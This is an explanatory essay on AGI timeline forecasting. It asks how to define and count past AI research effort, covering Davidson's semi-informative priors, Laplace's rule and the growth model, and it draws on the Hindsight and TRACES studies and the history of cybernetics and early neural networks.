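# What counts as AI research when measuring the effort spent on reaching AGI

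## Why a forecast of AGI needs a count of past research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software, either a single program or a collection of narrower ones, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. AGI has been one of the central aims of AI research since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which is usually considered the start of the field. Some forecasters use the amount of work done since then without producing AGI to estimate the probability that the next stretch of work will succeed.

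The simplest measure of that work is the number of years since 1956, but this counts a year in which a few dozen people worked on AI the same as a year in which tens of thousands did. Jonah Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, made this point in January 2014, arguing that funding, computing power and years of research, adjusted for quality, are more relevant inputs than calendar years. The unit here is the researcher-year, which is one year of full-time research by one person. Cumulative effort is the total number of researcher-years spent up to a given date.

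Adding up past research effort requires a rule about whose work counts as AI research. Two forecasters could agree on every historical fact, including who worked where, when and on what, and still get very different totals. One might count people who worked in AI laboratories or published at AI conferences, and get 500,000 researcher-years. The other might add the statisticians whose methods machine learning adopted and the engineers who designed the chips, and get 6 million. These totals are invented, but the disagreement is realistic, and more historical research wouldn't resolve it.

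Estimates of the present workforce already differ by more than that. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared three of them. The Canadian company Element AI counted about 22,000 researchers with doctorates who could work on AI, and thought only a quarter of them were ready to take research through to application. The research institute of the Chinese company Tencent put researchers and practitioners together at roughly 300,000. Diffbot, an AI firm, found over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. CSET traced the gaps to differences in both definition and measurement. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* asked whether the Element AI or the Tencent figure was correct. That may be a fair question for a company deciding whether to hire its own AI team, but a forecaster can't answer it until someone says what the number is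 for.

Growth rates also depend on the definition. According to VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing, but there's still a shortage* (2019), 22,400 people published at top AI conferences in 2018, 19% more than the year before. In the same talent survey, the number of people who described themselves on LinkedIn as AI professionals rose by 66% in a year.

All of these are headcounts for a single moment, whereas cumulative effort is a sum over decades. niplav (2025), an entrant in a contest for rough quantitative estimates, estimated this sum. The model starts with the ten to twelve people at Dartmouth and multiplies them by four or five to allow for colleagues elsewhere. It then assumes annual growth of 8–15% in good times, −5% to 10% in the two slumps known as AI winters, and 15–40% from 2012. The result is between 150,000 and 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.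 This 36-fold range comes only from the assumed growth rates and starting numbers. The model does not consider whether to include statisticians or chip engineers, so any uncertainty about the boundary (the rule for which work counts as AI research) is additional.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The method for turning a run of failures into a probability goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to work out how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising every day, and that before the first sunrise all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each sunrise then makes higher values of p more likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is four in five after three mornings and 101 in 102 after a hundred.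 Dividing sunrises by days would give 100%, which is far too confident after three mornings. Laplace's formula gives the same result as adding two days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing.

For AGI, each trial is a year of research instead of a day, and success means that AGI arrives. After N years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). Counting from 1956, there were 64 failed years by 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year, which seems reasonable enough.

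This reasoning goes wrong at the beginning of the record, when there are no failures yet, so N is zero and the chance is one half. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, it implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. (The chance of ten failures in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, which cancels down to 1/11.) Even without hindsight, they could have known that this was too optimistic, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The same error affects later forecasts, since the 1-in-66 figure is low only because of the 64 failures and doesn't account for the difficulty of the task.

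Laplace's rule has another defect, which matters when choosing a unit of effort. Its forecast depends on how long each trial lasts, even when the facts about AI research stay the same. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. If each lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's mathematics and replaces its fixed settings with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose.

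The most influential input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds, before any failures have been observed. Davidson estimates it from comparable undertakings. He lists eleven cases in which scientific and technical fields achieved something very ambitious, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes overstates the odds, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300 when a trial is one year. Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest a figure below 1/130. A figure much above 1/100 would imply implausibly many breakthroughs if it applied to every transformative technology that researchers are now pursuing. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value,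 and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that first estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a hundred trials fail. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the first of these updates the most reasonable and prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Using one virtual success also makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret. A probability of 1/300 then corresponds to 299 virtual failures, or imagined failed attempts before the real trials began, and it would take 299 real trials to have an even chance of success.

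The start date is the date from which failed trials are counted. Davidson mostly uses 1956. He also tries other dates, including 1945 (the year of the first digital computer) and 2000 (roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable).

Finally, the forecaster must define a trial, which is the unit of effort treated as one chance of producing AGI. This approach avoids the defect in Laplace's rule. A forecaster who fixes the chance of success over some period, say 10% in the first twenty years, can divide that period into years or months, because shorter trials get a smaller first-trial probability. Switching from years to researcher-years does change the forecast, because the number of researchers has changed over time. A forecast therefore needs a count of past research only when its trials are measured in research rather than calendar time.

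A reader of the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that the framework is useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to attach to one. Davidson's mathematics can also be read as a spread of belief about the total effort AGI will take, with no trials in it, and he does not claim that research really is a series of separate attempts. This answers the objection about probabilities, but someone adding up past research still has to decide where to start counting, and the reader is right that history offers no obvious place to do so.

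Davidson published the framework in March 2021, using evidence up to the end of 2020, and it deliberately ignores what AI has achieved. He asks what someone could reasonably believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and learned each year only how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and that AGI had not arrived. The framework excludes comparisons between AI systems and people, extrapolations of recent progress, and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive. His central figure, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, was therefore a starting point to be raised or lowered using other evidence. Davidson thought the AI systems of 2021 were a reason to lower the probability for the next few years, but a reader today would need to make a new adjustment based on current systems.

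He also grants that the exercise can be pointless, as it would be for estimating the release date of the next iPhone after Apple has announced it. Likewise, the count of past research matters less the more a forecaster trusts direct evidence about how close present systems are to AGI.

### Three ways to turn research into trials

Davidson compares three ways of converting research into trials, which differ in how much an extra researcher adds when many others are already working or have worked before. For example, a field might have long grown at a steady rate, with 100 researchers in 1960 and 10,000 in 2000.

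If each researcher-year counts as one trial, there were 100 trials in 1960 and 10,000 in 2000. This is an absolute trial, a fixed amount of effort that counts the same whenever it happens, so the ten-thousandth researcher adds as much as the first.

A trial can also be a 1% rise in the number of researchers within a year. The number of trials in a year depends on how many 1% steps it takes to build up that year's workforce, not on growth since the year before, so it increases with the logarithm of the workforce. With 10,000 researchers, 2000 has twice as many trials as 1960, which had 100, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. Each extra researcher in a year adds less than the one before, regardless of how much work was done in earlier years.

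Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% rise in cumulative effort, which is called a percentage trial. The next trial takes 100 researcher-years when the field has 10,000 behind it, and 10,000 when it has a million. A doubling of cumulative effort always contains about 70 trials. In the example, 1960 and 2000 each contain about a dozen, because the growth in researchers exactly offsets the rising effort each trial takes. If nobody had done any AI research before the start date, the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage rise. This definition therefore requires an early stock, which is the cumulative effort already spent when counting begins.

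### The growth model behind percentage trials

Davidson's case for percentage trials comes from economics. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the speed of technological progress depends on how many researchers are at work and on how far technology has already come. In words, the rate of progress equals a constant, times the number of researchers, times the present level of technology raised to some power. In symbols, with A for the level of AI technology, L for the number of AI researchers and δ for the constant:

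dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of current researchers. If φ is above zero, earlier results help them, as better tools would. If φ is below zero, each researcher achieves less because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas.

Davidson assumes that φ is below 1. If φ were 1, the percentage growth rate of A would be δ × L, so doubling a field's researchers would double its percentage rate of improvement. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate.

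With φ below 1 the equation has a simple solution. Divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. The researchers of each year accumulate into the cumulative effort, R, and the result is

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant.

A 1% rise in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether R is a thousand researcher-years or a million. That is a 2.01% rise in A if φ is 0.5 (so m is 2), and about 0.5% if φ is −1 (so m is 0.5). Davidson then assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% rise in cumulative effort, or percentage trial, therefore also has a constant chance of producing AGI.

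The assumption that φ is below 1 is the more secure of the two. Evidence from many fields of research supports it, though none of that evidence is specific to AI. The assumption that each 1% increase in technology brings the same chance of AGI is a judgement, and it is hard to test because A has no agreed unit. Davidson defends it as the proper way to express deep uncertainty, because he does not know even to the nearest power of ten how much effort AGI will take. A forecaster who felt sure that AGI would take between 2 and 4 million researcher-years would have no reason to accept this assumption.

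The same model would give absolute trials if φ were exactly 1, but Davidson sees no evidence that it is. It would also give them if each fixed increase in technology, rather than each percentage increase, had the same chance of producing AGI. Each successive 1% increase would then be more likely to produce AGI than the one before, and Davidson has not noticed impressive breakthroughs becoming more frequent in that way.

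Davidson also dislikes how absolute trials affect a forecast when the workforce grows exponentially. They concentrate the probability around one period, so that AGI looks far more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. And because each new year adds the same proportion of trials relative to all those that have already failed, the chance of AGI in the coming year would be as high as ever even after a thousand years of failure. The yearly-workforce definition avoids this and gives plausible-looking curves, but Davidson can find no simple connection between it and the growth model.

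People tend to join a field when it is going well, so a surge of new researchers is evidence that earlier research made progress. Under all three definitions, the surge counts only as more trials.

The boundary of what counts as AI research affects the forecast through the total effort to date, the early stock of research, and the growth rate. With absolute trials, the number of failures so far depends on the total, while with percentage trials it depends on the ratio of the total to the early stock. The growth rate determines how quickly new trials arrive.

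## Choosing a rule for what to include

A forecaster can decide whether a piece of work was AI research by what people called it (the label test), what the people doing it were trying to build (the aim test), or what it contributed to later AI systems (the contribution test). All three tests include training neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units that adjust as they learn) at a company trying to build AGI, and all three exclude marine biology. They give different results for much of the work in between, including most of the fields that make some totals of research effort so much bigger than others.

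### Label, aim and contribution

Under the label test, work counts if its authors or publishers called it AI. One good reason for the test's popularity is that the evidence is easy to get from journal titles, conference names and the subject headings in publication databases. Davidson relies on it too. His central figure for the growth of AI research, 11% a year, comes from a count of peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. The test includes both a university's logic group and a company's chatbot team. It excludes chip designers, most statisticians, and everyone who worked before 1955, when the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop introduced the term.

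AI's measured share of computer science research depends on which database and search terms are used. When Sinick and a co-author searched Microsoft's academic index, papers under the AI heading made up about 10% of computer science publications from 2005 to 2010. Adding the headings for machine learning and pattern recognition, computer vision, and natural language and speech raised the share to about 20%. On Google Scholar, the phrase "artificial intelligence" returned about 30% as many results as "computer science". Some papers are listed under several headings, and some that contain the phrase are not AI research, so it isn't clear which figure is best.

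More seriously, labels change with fashion and funding. After AI funding dried up in the late 1980s, many researchers continued similar work but called it machine learning, pattern recognition or informatics. When funding returned in the 2010s, people also applied the AI label to data analysis that would have had another name ten years earlier. Counting work by its label therefore exaggerates both the fall and the later rise in research.

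The aim test counts only people who were trying to build machines with general intelligence, whatever they called the project. A researcher in cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines, qualifies if he hoped to build an artificial brain. The test excludes most work on fraud detection or factory inspection, even if it appeared at an AI conference. To apply the test, a forecaster needs evidence of intentions from grant applications, laboratory mission statements, memoirs and interviews.

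There is little evidence of whether researchers were aiming at AGI. The Dartmouth proposal is unusually clear, because it conjectures that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that was described precisely enough. Most papers since then report a better method for some narrow task and don't mention whether the author saw it as a step towards anything larger. Grant applications are a doubtful guide, since applicants write what they expect funders to reward. AGI has been a central aim of the field, but that doesn't show what share of researchers pursued it. If one in ten did, the 500,000 researcher-years in the earlier invented example would fall to 50,000. A forecaster could estimate the share by judging a sample of papers, but two readers might well disagree about a chess program whose author regarded chess as a model of thought.

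Under the contribution test, work counts as AI research if AI systems came to depend on its results, whatever it was called or intended for. The forecaster starts with a present system and works backwards through citations, patents, textbooks and engineers' recollections. The test includes statistical methods from agriculture and medicine, and graphics processors designed for video games. It excludes a good deal of AI departments' work, because nobody now uses it.

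The test doesn't limit how far back to count. A language model depends on a training algorithm, which depends on calculus. It also runs on chips, which depend on the transistor, which depends on quantum mechanics. The test gives no reason to count the transistor but not calculus, so the forecaster has to add a separate cutoff, and that cutoff may matter more than the test.

### Matching the test to the purpose

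None of these tests is correct for every count, because forecasters can use a total of past research to represent either failed attempts at AGI or an input that advanced AI technology.

If each researcher-year is treated as a failed attempt to build AGI, it should be counted only if it had some chance of succeeding. A statistician who spent 1965 improving the design of crop trials was unlikely to discover AGI that year, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from her year about how hard AGI is to build. The aim test suits this purpose because trying to build something is usually the best available sign of having a chance of building it.

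The aim test also matches how Davidson estimates the first-trial probability. One of his comparison classes is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field "is explicitly trying to build". A forecaster who bases the odds of success on deliberate efforts should count failures on the same basis.

On Davidson's definition, AGI could be a collection of narrower programs, so it could in principle emerge from work that nobody intended to produce it. Someone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to count narrow projects as well. But the average narrow project is much less likely to complete AGI than a project with that goal, so including narrow projects would also require lowering the first-trial probability per researcher-year.

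The growth model behind percentage trials instead treats research as something that raises the level of technology, and its equation doesn't include researchers' intentions. If the statistician's method later improved learning algorithms, her year of work raised that level just as a year in an AI laboratory might have. The contribution test is therefore the right one here, but the forecaster should use it to choose fields, not individual successes. The model counts all working researchers, even though many of their ideas come to nothing, and its constant for research productivity already allows for an average amount of waste. Once a field qualifies, the forecaster should count all the research in it, including the failures.

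Sinick and his co-author suggested handling borrowed ideas differently, by treating theoretical progress from fields such as statistics as a separate input. This keeps the researcher count small, but the forecaster then has to measure theoretical progress, which is probably harder than counting statisticians.

Davidson's framework uses the total in both ways, because he derives percentage trials from the growth model and then treats each one as a failure. But the growth model is what makes one 1% step comparable with the next. So a forecaster who uses percentage trials should normally choose the contribution test, and one who treats each researcher-year as a separate attempt should choose the aim test.

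An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules collected from human specialists. Suppose a software firm had five people work on one from 1986 to 1990, and sold it to a bank to help with loan applications. If all of their work was research, the project took 20 researcher-years. All 20 count under the label test, because the firm advertised the product as AI. None count under the aim test, because the firm was trying to improve loan decisions rather than build AGI.

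The result of the contribution test depends on when someone applies it. In 1990 expert systems were a leading commercial form of AI, and better ways of writing rules looked like progress in AI. A forecaster who traces today's language models back to the work that contributed to them would probably not include the bank.

A count of failed attempts should therefore leave this project out. A count of inputs should too, unless expert systems as a whole qualify. The only firm reason to include the project is its AI label, which has no direct connection with either purpose. Counting by label is convenient, and it would also give the right growth rate, though the wrong total, if the share of irrelevant work stayed about the same over the years. That assumption is risky because fashions change.

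### The hindsight error

Other projects had very general aims but contributed little to today's leading AI systems. One is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 as an attempt to write down human common sense as a huge set of logical statements. A forecaster who counts only the lines of work that led to today's leading systems will exclude Cyc and much of symbolic AI, the approach based on explicit symbols and rules that dominated from the 1950s to the 1980s.

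This is a bad mistake in a count of failures, because the researchers who spent years on an approach that didn't produce AGI are the people the count is supposed to include. Leaving them out makes AGI look easier than the full record suggests.

Removing dead ends also distorts a count of inputs. Nobody can yet tell which current lines of research will fail, so a forecaster will remove old effort but leave recent effort in the count. Suppose a field had accumulated 10,000 researcher-years by 2000 and 40,000 by 2020. That is two doublings, or about 140 percentage trials. If the forecaster removes 8,000 researcher-years of abandoned work from before 2000, the totals become 2,000 and 32,000, which is four doublings, or about 280 trials, for the same twenty years of research.

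A large study by the US Defense Department shows how easily research that failed can be left out. In the 1960s, teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a night-vision scope. They looked for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced it back to the people who had developed it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, acknowledges that the teams followed only research that had ended up in a weapon. They did not investigate failures, which they found extremely hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but supplied a great deal of technology to later projects. The department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and the study can't show what fraction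 of that money produced nothing useful.

AI has cases like Navaho, which make it hard to separate the lines of research that worked from those that failed. For example, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, a method with roots in symbolic AI.

Still, someone could reply that the forecaster should exclude abandoned lines of research and count only failures on the present route. If AGI comes from large neural networks, the decades that other people spent writing logical rules may not help predict how much longer it will take.

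In 1970, however, symbolic AI was the current route, and a forecaster could have dismissed earlier work on neural networks in the same way. Anyone who restarts the count whenever the field changes direction will always have few failures on record. The new count also needs its own first-trial probability that would have been reasonable when work on that route began.

Excluding abandoned lines of research also risks counting evidence twice. People believe that neural networks are the right route largely because current systems perform so well, and Davidson deliberately leaves that evidence out of his starting estimate. A forecaster who uses it to exclude old failures would be using it again if they then raised the estimate because current systems are impressive. It seems safer to keep the abandoned lines in the main count and report the count without them beside it.

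### How far back to trace

Project Hindsight also shows what a cutoff does. If the older equipment had used a cruder version of some technology, the teams traced that technology back only to the time when the older equipment was developed, generally after 1945. They were more lenient with science, accepting some work from as early as 1935. They counted what they called events, each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science.

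Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 summary in *Science*, that only 10% of the innovations already existed when engineers designed the earlier weapons. The figure is low partly because the teams had set out to find what the earlier weapons lacked. Only 0.3% of the events came from undirected science, which is research meant to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

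The study's window was too short to fairly test the value of basic research, which looks nearly irrelevant on these figures. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon under development, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Much of the older science that the weapons relied on, such as Maxwell's equations, predated the window. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering therefore warned that the study supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

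The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored a study that looked much further back, in some cases to the 1850s. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials for computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping molecules in a frozen solid). The history of ferrites, for instance, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895. The researchers sorted events into nonmission research (done without a particular application in mind), research with a practical mission, and development. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, and all five innovations originated in it.

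We can use the TRACES figures to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the window. About 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year limit would have excluded all of these earlier events, reducing nonmission research from about 70% of the total to roughly half.

That is a large change, but the studies still differ widely. Hindsight mostly covered improved versions of existing weapons, whereas TRACES covered civilian inventions, which probably draw more on new science. The studies also defined their categories differently. Each sponsor got a result that suited its budget, which is a reason for some caution about both.

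A 20-year window ending in 2026 would begin in 2006, so it would exclude the 1986 work that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and most of the statistics that machine learning uses. An 85-year window would include the first mathematical models of neurons, from 1943. With percentage trials, contributions from before the start date go into the early stock, so the length of the window partly determines its size.

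A date alone does not determine how widely to search. Each Hindsight team had about three months per weapon, and none believed it had found every contribution. The 710 events they identified were perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. Coverage ranged from 20% for a transport aircraft to over 95% for two naval mines. When two teams separately studied the same torpedo, one investigated almost 40% more events than the other, but their breakdowns by cost and funding source were much the same. In a count of contributions to AI, the proportions would probably also be more reliable than the total.

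### Fractional counting

Few fields pass or fail the contribution test as a whole, so a forecaster can use fractional counting, which includes a stated share of a field's effort instead of all or none of it. In the earlier invented example, where the total was either 500,000 or 6 million researcher-years, counting 10% of the neighbouring fields' work gives 1.05 million, and counting 30% gives 2.15 million. This range is much narrower, but the forecaster has to justify the percentages.

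The percentage can mean the share of a field's work that AI came to rely on. If one statistician in ten worked on methods that machine learning adopted, the forecaster counts 10% of the field's effort. Or it can mean AI's share of the benefit. If AI accounts for a tenth of all uses of a method, the forecaster counts a tenth of the effort behind it.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering faced the question of benefit when it compared the cost of research with its value. More than 80% of the events it studied had found a use in more than one weapon. It concluded that a fair comparison would have to divide the cost of an advance among all the weapons that used it, or credit the advance with part of the value of each. Such shares are needed in accounting, where they have to add up to the total cost, but they make less sense in a forecast, because AI gets the full benefit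 of a statistical method however many epidemiologists also use it. For a count of inputs, the share of the work is therefore the better choice.

There is no obvious way to weight contributions by importance. The Hindsight report gives the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had still been bulky and unreliable. Every part was necessary, so the study treated all contributions to a weapon as equally valuable. That was a practical convention, and a forecaster would need a similar one for AI. A language model needs both its chips and its training algorithm, and examining the model doesn't show how to split the credit between them.

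The forecaster could sample a field's papers from each decade and estimate what proportion contributed to AI methods. A separate share for each decade is better than a single one because the field may have become more relevant to AI over time, in which case a single share would give the wrong growth rate.

The table gives a first judgement on each of the seven disputed fields. "Partly" means that a fraction makes more sense than a yes or no.

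| Field | Label test | Aim test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Mostly no: much of it predates the term, and the field had its own name | Partly: some researchers wanted to build artificial minds, others to regulate machines | Partly: its models of neurons and feedback influenced later work |
| Early neural networks | Partly: the first models predate the term, but later writers often call them AI | Mostly yes: many researchers hoped to reproduce learning or perception in general | Yes: today's neural networks descend from them |
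| Statistics | No: statisticians published under their own heading | No: they wanted to draw conclusions from data | Partly: machine learning uses some of its methods, but much of the field has no link to AI |
| Control theory | No: it belonged to engineering | No: engineers wanted stable aircraft and factories | Partly: it supplied ideas for programs that learn by trial and error |
| Computer vision | Depends on the database: some list it separately from AI | Partly: some researchers studied perception in general, others inspected products or medical scans | Largely yes: image recognition helped to establish modern neural networks |
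| Speech recognition | Depends on the database: it often shares a heading with language processing | Mostly no: the usual goal was accurate transcription | Partly: it helped to develop statistical models of language |
| Chip engineering | No: it belonged to electronics | No: designers wanted faster computers and better graphics | Yes, though a forecaster may prefer to count computing power as a separate input |

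## Setting the start date: cybernetics and early neural networks

Cybernetics and early neural network research both began before the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so counting them as AI research may change the start date as well as the total effort. Davidson defines the start date as a time before which the failure to develop AGI gives very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. A forecaster who starts in 1956 therefore assumes that the failures of the 1940s give very little evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on what people were trying to do in the 1940s.

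### Cybernetics before Dartmouth

Cybernetics was the study of feedback, self-regulation and learning in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the subject and published its best-known book in 1948. A system with feedback uses the results of its actions to adjust what it does next. The governor on a steam engine, for example, closes the valve a little when the engine runs too fast and opens it when the engine slows down, which keeps the speed steady. Wiener, who had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, thought that nervous systems relied on the same principle. Someone reaching for a cup keeps correcting their hand's movement based on how far it still has to go.

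The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts instead used logic to model the brain. Their 1943 paper describes a simplified neuron that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold, provided no blocking input is active, and otherwise stays silent. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs do, so it computes "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". Blocking inputs make "not" possible, so a network of these neurons can evaluate any statement in elementary logic.

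McCulloch and Pitts gave no practical procedure for training these networks. In the 1950s, researchers combined the simplified neurons with the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that connections between neurons change with use (Olazaran 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Marvin Minsky, later a leading figure in symbolic AI, was one of the first to build a machine based on this combination.

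The historian Lily Kay describes the 1943 paper as a foundation for cybernetics, computer science, AI and, above all, neural networks. It also influenced computer hardware. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, it inspired the mathematician John von Neumann to call the logic circuits in his 1945 computer design "neurons". So the paper passes the contribution test through its influence on both neural networks and the computers that run them.

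Other cyberneticians built devices. In the late 1940s the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby made the homeostat, four linked electrical units that changed their own settings after a disturbance until the system was stable again. At about the same time Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards light and could return to a charging point. Between 1946 and 1953 the Macy Foundation sponsored conferences on cybernetics, where participants debated how brains resembled computers and whether machines could learn from their surroundings.

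It is hard to say how many of these people pass the aim test. Ashby, who called his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, probably does. The anthropologists who attended the Macy conferences do not. Olazaran describes cybernetics as a movement that affected many specialties, from engineering to the social sciences, rather than a clearly defined area of research, and there is no list of members to count.

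Many of those who do pass had other jobs. John McCarthy, the mathematician who organised the Dartmouth workshop, became interested in machine intelligence in 1949 but worked on it only part-time for several years. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the first continuous work on AI using computers began in 1954, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Before that, he thought, people had written papers on the subject without working on it full-time. A count in researcher-years should include only the time these people spent on AI.

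Even a generous estimate of the work done on cybernetics adds little to a modern total. Suppose 500 people had worked on it full-time in every year from 1943 to 1955, which is surely too many. That would be 6,500 researcher-years, or about 0.4% of niplav's mean estimate of 1.7 million. If each researcher-year is a trial, a forecaster can safely leave cybernetics out. But if each trial is a percentage increase in cumulative researcher-years, cybernetics belongs in the early stock, because a few thousand researcher-years may matter a great deal there.

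### Why the field took a new name

McCarthy gave two explanations for choosing the name "artificial intelligence". The first was that he wanted a name that stated the summer project's goal openly. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a book, and McCarthy found many of them pedestrian. Shannon wanted to call the book *Automata Studies* because he thought any title suggesting machine intelligence would seem arrogant.

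McCarthy's second explanation, in his review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, posted online in 2000, was that he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He considered the older field's concentration on analog feedback misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. His reasons were partly about method and partly about whose follower he would appear to be. A forecaster who uses the label test therefore gets a count that depends partly on McCarthy's choice of allegiance.

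Historians also find the boundary unclear. Ronald Kline, who used unpublished archives to study the origins of the Dartmouth workshop, describes complex relationships in the 1950s between cybernetics, AI and automata studies (the theory of abstract machines). In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists mathematicians, psychologists, neuroscientists, programmers and electrical engineers among the workshop's participants. Much the same mix of professions had produced cybernetics.

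The workshop also did not bring a sudden increase in research. As McCarthy remembered it, those who already worked on AI mostly continued with their previous approaches, and those who worked on other problems did not start on AI. Most participants came for short periods, and they did no real joint work. He believed the workshop mattered because it named the subject and made its aim explicit. That makes 1956 a convenient start date, but researchers were already pursuing the aim before then.

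Newell and Simon, two of the field's founders, came to Dartmouth with results from a program that proved theorems in logic, but for some years they called their work "complex information processing". The label test, applied as a strict search for "artificial intelligence", would miss their papers from those years, even though McCarthy thought Newell deserved to be called the first computer-based AI professional.

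Communications of the ACM describes AI as a brand that at first took in several existing lines of research, including neural networks. During the 1960s, the field's leaders drew firmer boundaries that excluded some topics inherited from cybernetics, along with the people who worked on them. Newell observed that researchers who studied continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers ended up in computer science. If a forecaster counts only the second group, whether someone's work counts as AI can depend on which department employed them.

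A better argument for starting in 1956 rests on McCarthy's claim that Dartmouth was where people first publicly emphasised programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the way to achieve AI. He said that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and even von Neumann had not thought in those terms. If they were right about the goal but had no workable means of reaching it, their failures are weak evidence of how hard the task became once programmable computers were available.

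This argument is reasonable, but I give it only moderate weight, for two reasons. First, in 1950 Alan Turing had already proposed programming computers to think, though McCarthy found that few of the early AI researchers had read him. Second, modern AI owes a great deal to the approach that McCarthy rejected. A neural network runs as a program, but it gets most of its abilities from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the recent success of neural networks as a revival of the adaptive machines of the cybernetic era.

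### Neural networks from the perceptron to the 1980s

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a neural network that learns to sort patterns into classes. Each input has a weight, and the output unit fires if the weights of the active inputs add up to more than a threshold. The perceptron trains on one labelled example at a time, raising the weights of the active inputs if the unit fails to fire when it should and lowering them if it fires when it shouldn't. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff devised a related method that changes the weights in proportion to the error. Widrow's group built a machine called Madaline, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute built one called Minos.

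In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on only if exactly one of two inputs is on. For a single unit to compute it, each input's weight must exceed the threshold, so that either input alone turns the unit on. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit must be off when both inputs are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, and the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are on. A network with a further layer can solve the problem, but at the time there was no generally accepted way to train one.

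Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, found that the main criticisms in Minsky and Papert's book were known by the mid-1960s and had damaged neural network research before the book appeared. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official history, in which the book ended this research by showing that the approach must be abandoned, resulted from the institutional success of symbolic AI. A forecaster who relies on that history could easily record two decades of neural network research as ending in 1969, when much of it had only moved elsewhere.

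The three American groups responded differently to the crisis. Widrow and his colleagues applied their methods to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove noise or echoes from a signal. The Stanford Research Institute group switched to symbolic AI and began a robotics project. Rosenblatt's group acknowledged its machines' limitations but kept looking for solutions within neural networks. People who did similar research in 1962 would therefore fall on different sides of any boundary around AI research by 1970.

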